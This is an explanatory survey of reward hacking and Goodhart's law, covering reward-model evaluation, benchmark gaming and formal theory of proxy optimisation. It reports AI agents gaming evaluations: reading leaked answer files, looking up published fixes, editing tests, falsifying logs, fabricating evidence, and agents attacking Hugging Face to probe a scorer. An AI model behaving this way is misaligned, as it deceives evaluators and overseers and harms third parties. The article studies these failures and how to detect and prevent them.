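Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested how well different measures of reward models predicted human votes. They trained nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different popular reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the results from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model. Among the measures tried, accuracy on pairs of responses that people had compared best predicted the votes, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated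 negatively with the votes.

The correlation of 0.77 supports judging reward models by accuracy, provided that the pairs resemble real use. But it comes from only nine cases, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also gives the policy less opportunity to find outputs that the reward model overrates, because it learns from pairs that the reward model has ranked beforehand.

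### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still be of little use in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low *reward variance*, which measures how widely scores differ among the outputs the policy is likely to produce. If the likely outputs score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, their order may be perfect, but the scores are so close to their average that each update is tiny.

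Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to any measure of reward, including the true one. In a simplified setting where each output has its own adjustable probability, they also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while one that misorders almost every pair is fast. The second model needs only to score one good output far above everything else.

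To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from other models. A sixth proxy kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores closer together. The table shows three of the six proxies and the true reward on a common scale.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
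|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment deliberately including an accurate model with squeezed scores, so it doesn't mean that accuracy usually does harm.

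Accuracy matters more as training continues. When a policy was trained on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner than when it was trained on the true reward directly, and could eventually fall. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy being trained. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so variance is irrelevant and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should also reduce the effect of variance but enlarges any noise in the scores.

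Wen and colleagues and Razin and colleagues disagree about whether a reward model's accuracy should be tested on outputs from the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues found that reward models accurate only on other models' outputs worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sampling test responses from the policy. The results probably differ because Wen and colleagues' random label reversals spread errors fairly evenly over all kinds of output, whereas Razin and colleagues' reward models had learned from different kinds of output and so made errors on different kinds.

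### Tests with more reward models

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses, choosing among responses and training a policy. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses, the correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87. They then used 17 of the models to train policies with PPO. Very low benchmark scores predicted weak results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement.

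Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, three times per combination, for 156 runs in all. They also tested a modified accuracy that ignores a misordered pair if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training will generally make that response less likely anyway. In the example with four replies, model A's average score is 0.50, so its error no longer counts and its modified accuracy is 100%, while model B's remains 83%. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain less well than accuracy on the training prompts. Another reward model again served as the true reward, though the pattern was similar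 when a GPT model judged the results.

Some reward model errors even help training. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output had a true reward of 1, a more common mediocre output had 0.8, and the rest had −1. Training on these true values first moved the policy to the mediocre output, where it stalled. Wrongly scoring that output −1 sent the policy straight to the best one. Partial credit can cause the same delay. In another case, a small model had to satisfy two instructions, one much easier than the other. Giving half a point for each sometimes taught it only the easy one, but it learned both when rewarded only for satisfying them together.

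### A small testbed for answer checkers

The same question arises for the rules that extract a final answer in RLVR. In an open testbed published in June 2026, one researcher compared three such rules. The researcher first scored each rule by F1 against a language-model judge's verdicts on 500 outputs. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted. The researcher then used each rule as the reward in a separate GRPO run, training a model of only 0.5 billion parameters on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The judge marked the trained models on 50 new problems.

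| Extraction rule | Agreement with judge (F1) | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the text | 0.938 | 0.320 |
| Right number anywhere in the text | 0.813 | 0.460 |
| Number inside the required tags | 0.473 | 0.480 |

The untrained model scored 0.460, so the rule that agreed best with the judge produced the worst model. But each result comes from a single run, and the gap between 0.320 and 0.460 is seven problems, about one and a half standard errors. The order also changed when the model sampled its answers at random instead of always taking the most probable next token. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that agreement with the judge may fail to predict training results.

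Agreement measured before training can go out of date because training changes the model's outputs. The tag rule scored poorly at first because the untrained model often left out the tags. Training with this rule raised the share of outputs with correct tags from 0.417 to 0.890, which removed much of the cause of the rule's errors. The reported accuracy under this rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but part of that rise came from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

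Another run rewarded the tags alone. Correct formatting rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. This was also a single run, but the drop in accuracy was much larger, and most of it happened within 20 steps. A program can check tags almost perfectly, so the problem was what the reward measured rather than how accurately it measured it. A reward that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and formatting at 0.3 improved both scores.

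### Testing a scorer before optimising against it

Accuracy on a general benchmark is still an easy way to discard the worst candidates. For the rest, the most useful comparisons are between highly scored outputs from the policy that the reward model will train. Restricting the four-reply example to replies that score above the policy's average leaves one pair, which model A gets right and model B gets wrong. Developers can collect such outputs without training the policy, using best-of-n sampling, and have people judge them. They need to repeat the check during training, because the policy will start producing outputs that it rarely or never produced before.

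Evaluators should also check how widely a reward model's scores spread on the outputs the policy is likely to produce. A wide spread is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality. RewardBench 2 tests a version of this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should put a larger score gap between right and wrong answers than between one right answer and another.

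Average accuracy can also hide a subject where the reward model is weak, and training will exploit that weakness. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted the human votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. None of these measures has proved reliable enough to replace a short trial run with the intended policy and algorithm, judged by people or by a test not used in the reward.

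## Benchmark scores as targets

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare finished models. A benchmark score can rise without any gain in ability, even if nobody trains on the benchmark. Developers may publish only the best-scoring of a model's many versions or rewrite its instructions to suit the grader, and an agent may find the answers during the test.

### Publishing the best of many versions

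On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare anonymous models and vote between them. The site uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies had privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the scores they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

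Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. To measure this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

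The site's operators objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on how widely the researchers had assumed scores would vary. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 52%, and expected it to disappear as new votes came in. They also noted that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for.

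The overlapping margins don't refute the criticism, because a company that publishes only its higher score benefits from this kind of chance difference. Fresh votes are a better response, since they gradually correct a lucky score. But the operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated identical submissions, so it measured only luck. Real versions differ, and companies can also use private testing to find the one that voters like best, an advantage that new votes won't remove.

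According to The Decoder, the operators consider this second effect "a positive thing" because it helps developers satisfy millions of people. That is reasonable if the votes measure what users need and users receive the version that won. The listed version of Llama 4 was not the one Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the listed version for human preference. They then added the public version to the site.

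Private tests also give companies more user prompts, which they can use for ordinary training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge.

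Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time per company. LMArena instead planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would correct for lucky scores, but companies could still test any number of versions privately.

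### Prompts fitted to the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for reviewing contracts. One language model decides whether a clause breaks company policy, marks the offending words and explains its decision. A second model, the judge, compares the explanation with a human reviewer's. A third model rewrites the first model's instructions, and the system keeps revisions that don't lower the score.

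In one case, the rewriting model found that the judge favored certain stock terms. It changed the prompt so that the reviewing model added a fixed preamble full of these terms to every explanation. This is the revision mentioned earlier, which raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving the reviewing model's precision at finding defects. None of the models' parameters changed. Wahi doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages, and each policy test set had fewer than 20, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The cause is clearer because the preamble was visible in the prompt.

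Another failure came from a default score rather than a language model's misjudgment. While an early version of the system was tuning a judge that rated computer code from 1 to 5, the rewriting model replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 for everything. Because the reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the placeholder as the best guide.

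Improving the judge helped only a little. Four rounds of changes to its guide produced no lasting gain. Making the judge write its explanation before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of five code repositories out of 54. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a judge's guide to the true outcomes of agents' attempts. The share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of only three attempts.

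### Finding the answer during the test

In early tests, Wahi's agents also got perfect scores by reading the expected responses in files left over from previous evaluations. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, while agents given the same instructions in a sealed environment scored 68.1%. A faulty case exposed the problem because the agents passed it even though its answer key required them to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no genuine analysis would do. Wahi now plants impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

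Agents can also look up published bug fixes during coding benchmarks, as the Qwen Team's model did in training. In June 2026, the coding-software company Cursor published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that a language model read the logs of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix. Most of these lookups used the public web, and the rest used the project's stored history.

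Cursor then removed the project histories, blocked web access except for software packages, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% figure overstates how much Opus's score depended on lookups. If Opus had been unable to solve any of the problems whose fixes it retrieved, its score would have fallen to about 32%. Opus could solve roughly three-quarters of those problems without help, assuming the auditor classified the attempts correctly. An agent may look up a fix it could have worked out because looking it up is easier.

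The restrictions also changed comparisons between models. These are scores on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, at each model's highest listed effort setting.

| Model | Usual access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, and Composer dropped from second place to last. Newer Claude models lost more than older ones, but the GPT models showed no such trend. Agents tried to look up fixes more often when told to work without stopping.

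METR faced a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which it had detected cheating (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
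|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this underestimates a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly, as Opus apparently could in Cursor's test. Counting cheating as success overestimates a model that couldn't have solved all of them honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

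In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, caused harm outside the benchmark while trying to pass it. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the first agents to look for ways to cheat had tasks that mistakes in the benchmark had made impossible.

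They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. They believed the scorer would check whether they had reached each answer in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. Some details remain uncertain because the investigators had more than a thousand very long logs to examine and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

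### The user's instructions and the evaluator's intent

The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But an agent that looks up a bug fix may not have broken any instruction if nobody told it to stay off the web. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use a definition of evaluation cheating that covers both cases. A model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement invalid.

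Under this definition, the evaluator's intent is what counts, as NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, explains. A bug-fixing benchmark is supposed to predict how well an agent will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. An agent that copies a published fix passes without using that skill, and it would have nothing to copy for a new bug. The prediction is equally wrong whether or not the instructions allowed the agent to search for the fix. Comparisons also become unfair, because a model that keeps to the purpose of the test can score lower than one that doesn't.

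A benchmark score can also miss behavior that a user would want to know about. CAISI found agents editing the test files on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of real bugs, but the edits had no effect on their scores because the scoring software restores those files before it grades the code.

In logs from 2025 and earlier, CAISI confirmed successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of attempts, depending on the benchmark and the method. These figures are minimums because its search could miss cases, and unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. The gap between these figures and Cursor's 63% doesn't establish a trend, because Cursor tested a newer model on a different benchmark and counted lookups as a share of successes.

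An agent can also pass without either solving the task honestly or deliberately cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls such cases "unearned passes". In one, an agent retrieved only the opening of an article about famous artworks, but stated a work's position in the article's list and said the article confirmed it. The agent probably made this up. Blocking lookups would not have prevented it, but someone reading the log could see that the evidence was missing.

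### Audits, restrictions and replacements

Evaluators have therefore begun to read logs routinely. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, several language models are given the intended solution and review each attempt, and people check what they flag. Such audits depend on accurate logs. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the logs that METR evaluated.

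CAISI also restricts internet access. It now runs coding tests offline, and its cybersecurity tests allow only software packages and approved websites. Programmers and security researchers normally consult documentation online, so these limits may lead a test to underestimate what an agent can do at work. Evaluators have to decide whether finding information is part of the skill they want to measure.

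Clear rules help keep comparisons fair. CAISI recommends telling the model exactly the rules the evaluator will enforce, then failing any attempt that breaks one. Its own instructions for one cybersecurity test had banned looking up additional information about a software flaw. That ruled out downloading the program's source code, which human researchers often do.

Other evaluators change the tasks. *Multi-step SWE* alters the values in public test suites so that an agent can't pass by storing the published outputs. Terminal-Bench's developers revised 28 of its 89 command-line tasks after a community review. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds a folder of solutions to the revised tasks and uses software to record whether an agent uses the folder, which measures cheating directly instead of trying to find it afterwards.

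When a benchmark has too many faults, evaluators may abandon it. OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified because of design flaws and leaked answers, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, and others rejected correct work for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned. By the time OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. High scores on tasks with unstated requirements are suspicious, since an agent can hardly meet those requirements except by luck or by seeing the original fix.

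Reporting scores with and without suspect attempts takes less work than building a new benchmark. It also shows how much a result depends on the evaluator's choices. Together, METR's three time horizons supported a much more cautious conclusion than any one of them would have alone.

### What a confirmed gain can show

Some benchmark gains remain after the loopholes are closed. With access restricted, Opus 4.8 still beat Opus 4.6 by 6 points on the same tasks. This is evidence that Opus 4.8 is better at programming, although some of the bugs were years old and it may have memorised more of the fixes in training.

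A higher score on new or hidden problems is less likely to come from memorisation. Wahi used 81 of 100 contract cases to improve a prompt and held back the other 19 to test it. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the first group and by 10.5 on the second. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases means only two more passes, which could easily be chance.

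Hidden cases also don't protect against a faulty judge. If the judge rewards certain words, a preamble containing them will raise scores on new cases as much as on old ones. In the later paper on the three routes to reward hacking, Wahi therefore separates testing on new inputs, which can reveal memorised cases, from testing with a new evaluator, which can reveal tricks that work on only one judge. A gain that persists in both tests is much harder to attribute to memorisation or to one judge's flaws.

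Comparing scores across several benchmarks can help reveal when a model has found a shortcut. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Scores on other benchmarks did not show the same jump, so the team suspected a shortcut. They found that the test environments still contained the projects' later history.

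Hidden answers have to stay inaccessible to the agent while it works. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an Anthropic investigation of BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the encoded answers. It succeeded in two attempts and failed in sixteen. A hidden set also loses value if developers keep using its score to choose between versions, because they are then selecting for high scores on it, as companies did with private tests on Chatbot Arena.

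Even a perfectly protected test can show only what its scoring rule measures. Scoring hidden questions for accuracy still rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". The hidden tests in *SpecBench* revealed more because they also checked whether features worked together.

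## What the cases share and how far theory explains it

In each of the seven cases, a score replaced an intended goal that was harder to measure, and raising the score advanced that goal less than one would expect from the higher scores.

| Metric | What it left out | What happened to the intended goal | How the gap came to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU and ROUGE | Meaning and readability | Stalled in Google's translator, fell in summaries trained on ROUGE alone | Human ratings | Keep likelihood in the objective, or learn the reward from human judgments |
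| Final-answer accuracy in mathematics | Sound reasoning | Right answers rose, but the reasoning often grew less informative | Reading solutions, repeated attempts, random rewards | Grade the proof, or check it in Lean |
| Accuracy with no charge for errors | The difference between a wrong answer and "I don't know" | Accuracy rose, but overconfidence remained | Counting errors and abstentions separately | Penalise errors, or reward honest confidence |
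| Partial credit for style or behaviour | Whether the answer was right | Fell | Accuracy on held-out questions | Give the extra points only with a right answer |
| Unit tests passed | Untested behaviour, and how the agent got its code | Varied from large gains to almost no working code | Hidden tests, impossible tasks, logs | Hidden tests, blockers, monitors |
| Accuracy of a reward model | Which errors training will exploit | Rose or collapsed at similar accuracy | Training a policy with each reward model | Test on the policy's own best-scoring outputs |
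| Benchmark scores | Whether the score came from the intended skill | Stalled, or rose less than the score | Logs, and reruns with restricted access | Restrict access, replace tasks, report suspect attempts |

In every case, someone found the gap between the score and the intended goal by using a check other than the score being optimised. The outcomes vary much more. Since every proxy has errors, a useful theory has to explain why optimising the score improves performance on the goal in some cases, but stalls or worsens it in others.

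### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the relation between a proxy and a goal.

*Regressional* failure occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Similarly, when a company tests several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishes the highest score, that score is partly due to luck.

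*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those for which the proxy tracked the goal. The relation may have been a simplification that held only in the usual range, or it may change beyond some limit, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Summarisation models trained on ROUGE alone are an example of the first case. Ordinary summaries consist of whole sentences, so word overlap could track quality without measuring grammar, until training produced fragments. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

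In *causal* failure, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal, even if the two were previously correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters pupils' marks. The contract reviewer's preamble worked similarly. The terms the judge scored highly may once have been a sign of good explanations, but adding them to every explanation did not help the reviewer detect defects. An agent that edits its own tests also changes the measure directly.

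*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. The agent may game a measure that it knows somebody will use, or the reward itself may give it the motive. The standard example of the second case is a story about colonial India, where officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The companies on Chatbot Arena belong here as well as under regressional failure. It is less clear whether a model in training belongs here. No such motive is needed for GRPO to reinforce a false positive, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how their scorer worked are much closer to the cobra breeders.

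None of the four descriptions fits accuracy scoring well. Guessing scores higher than "I don't know" from the first training step, even without noise, unusual outputs or tampering, because the scoring rule gives too little credit for abstaining. Goodhart's name also fits regressional failure poorly, because the goal still improves, just more slowly than the score. The labels help describe a failure, but predicting its size requires a model of the errors.

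### Selecting for value and error together

Suppose each output's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of a high score. The output with the highest score therefore has an average true value of only 1.77.

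Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When value and error are independent, normal and average 0, the expected value of an output with score s is

s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of a high score would be value.

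The table extends the example to other numbers of draws. Its last column gives the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy in nats (natural-log units), calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n. Wahi treats this formula as an upper bound.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Average score of the chosen output | Average value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
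| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

The gap widens as n grows, but the value keeps rising too, so optimisation in this model is disappointing but never harmful. The model can explain a leaderboard score that is high by luck, but not a decline in the intended goal. By the relation Wen and colleagues derived, a reward model with errors of this size would order 75% of random pairs correctly.

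### Heavy-tailed errors

The result can be worse if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than on any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what happens when such errors are independent of value and their tail is heavy enough compared with the tail of the values. As the score required for selection rises, the average value of the selected outputs falls back to what it would be without selection. This is because an extreme score then nearly always comes from one extreme error, which carries no information about value.

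A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose that the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produced such outputs 0.1% of the time would raise its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If it instead produced errors above a million, 0.001% of the time, the gain would be the same but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. If the probability fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, raising the average score by 10 in this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

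Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result *catastrophic Goodhart*, because the score can rise without limit while the value stays no better than the starting model's. They proved that policies with this property exist, not that training will find them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

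Most of the seven cases can't involve the catastrophic version, because it requires an unbounded reward, and BLEU, F1 and a verifier's score of 0 or 1 all have a maximum. Learned reward models generally have no maximum, so Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the resulting distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

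They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the starting model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. This is evidence against an exploit of that reward model that a policy could use while staying close to the starting model, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

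Where heavy tails do occur, designers can limit how much more likely any output becomes. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that a cap on the odds ratio of every action still gives positive true value when a KL penalty fails. The first policy in the example above made a class of outputs a billion times more likely, which a cap of 100 would have ruled out. Clipping the reward is simpler but can create a new mismatch. A share-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large.

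Even light-tailed errors can do damage if they depend on value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal, and the score is exact for outputs with a value below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre outputs in between, the score includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. This error averages zero at every level of value, so the score looks unbiased. But mediocre outputs score above 5 nearly 20,000 times as often as excellent ones, so heavy best-of-n selection returns almost only mediocre outputs and passes over excellent ones it could have found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and value explains why true reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

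### Wrong answers that pass

A different calculation applies when the verifier returns only 0 or 1. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts and the verifier wrongly accepts another 0.5%. Training maximises the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. True and false passes both score 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and their ratio stays at 4 to 1.

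The table compares this task with one that the model never truly solves, where the verifier still accepts 0.5% of attempts.

| Penalty weight β | Solvable task: passes | Solvable task: true successes | Unsolvable task: passes | Unsolvable task: true successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 58.3% | 46.7% | 21.5% | 0% |
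| 0.1 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 99.1% | 0% |

Under full optimisation, the two tasks cannot be distinguished by pass rate, which approaches 100% on both. True success approaches 80% on the first task and stays at zero on the second.

The first task resembles much of the training in mathematics, where a flawed verifier still led to many more right answers. True success on this task rises fortyfold, although one in five of the answers that pass is wrong. In the second task only wrong solutions pass, as in coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. If a training set had nine tasks of the first kind for each one of the second, training would end with a pass rate near 100% and true success of 72%.

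Training can also exploit some tasks faster than others. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 18% on the solvable task and 4% on the unsolvable one. False solutions to the hardest tasks would therefore tend to spread later, after early checks had shown mostly genuine progress.

Best-of-n keeps the same ratio if it chooses at random among accepted outputs. With 100 draws on the first task, it finds at least one accepted output 92% of the time, and the one it chooses is then correct four-fifths of the time. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has no fixed endpoint, because any mixture of accepted outputs scores 100%. The mixture it reaches depends on the course of training. Even with a penalty, the calculation leaves out the effect of training on many tasks at once, which changed the share of accepted outputs that were wrong in the multiplication experiment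 by Li and colleagues.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows the proxy's errors. A designer who doesn't might prefer a proxy that is safe to optimise regardless, and Skalse and colleagues worked out when one exists. By their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A pair that ties under either reward doesn't count.

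In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true value.

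Equal rewards can also produce the wrong ranking. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two total 2.5. A test suite that counts every test equally can likewise rank a program that passes two minor tests above one that passes a single vital test.

The proxy that rewarded cleaning two rooms was unhackable only because the robot could not act at random. If the robot may clean a room on some days and not on others, cleaning the attic every second day earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and 0.5 in true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 from the proxy and 1 in true reward. The two rewards rank these behaviors in opposite order, so the proxy is now hackable.

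Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies lets action probabilities vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same reward or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the set to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change this. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions and a reward that depends on the current state and action. Training a language model adjusts probabilities continuously, so under these assumptions no useful simplification of the goal is completely safe from hacking.

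For a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor identical to the true ranking. This applies to a team choosing among twenty finished models. But the theorem doesn't show which proxies are unhackable, and it gives no reason to think that a particular benchmark is one of them.

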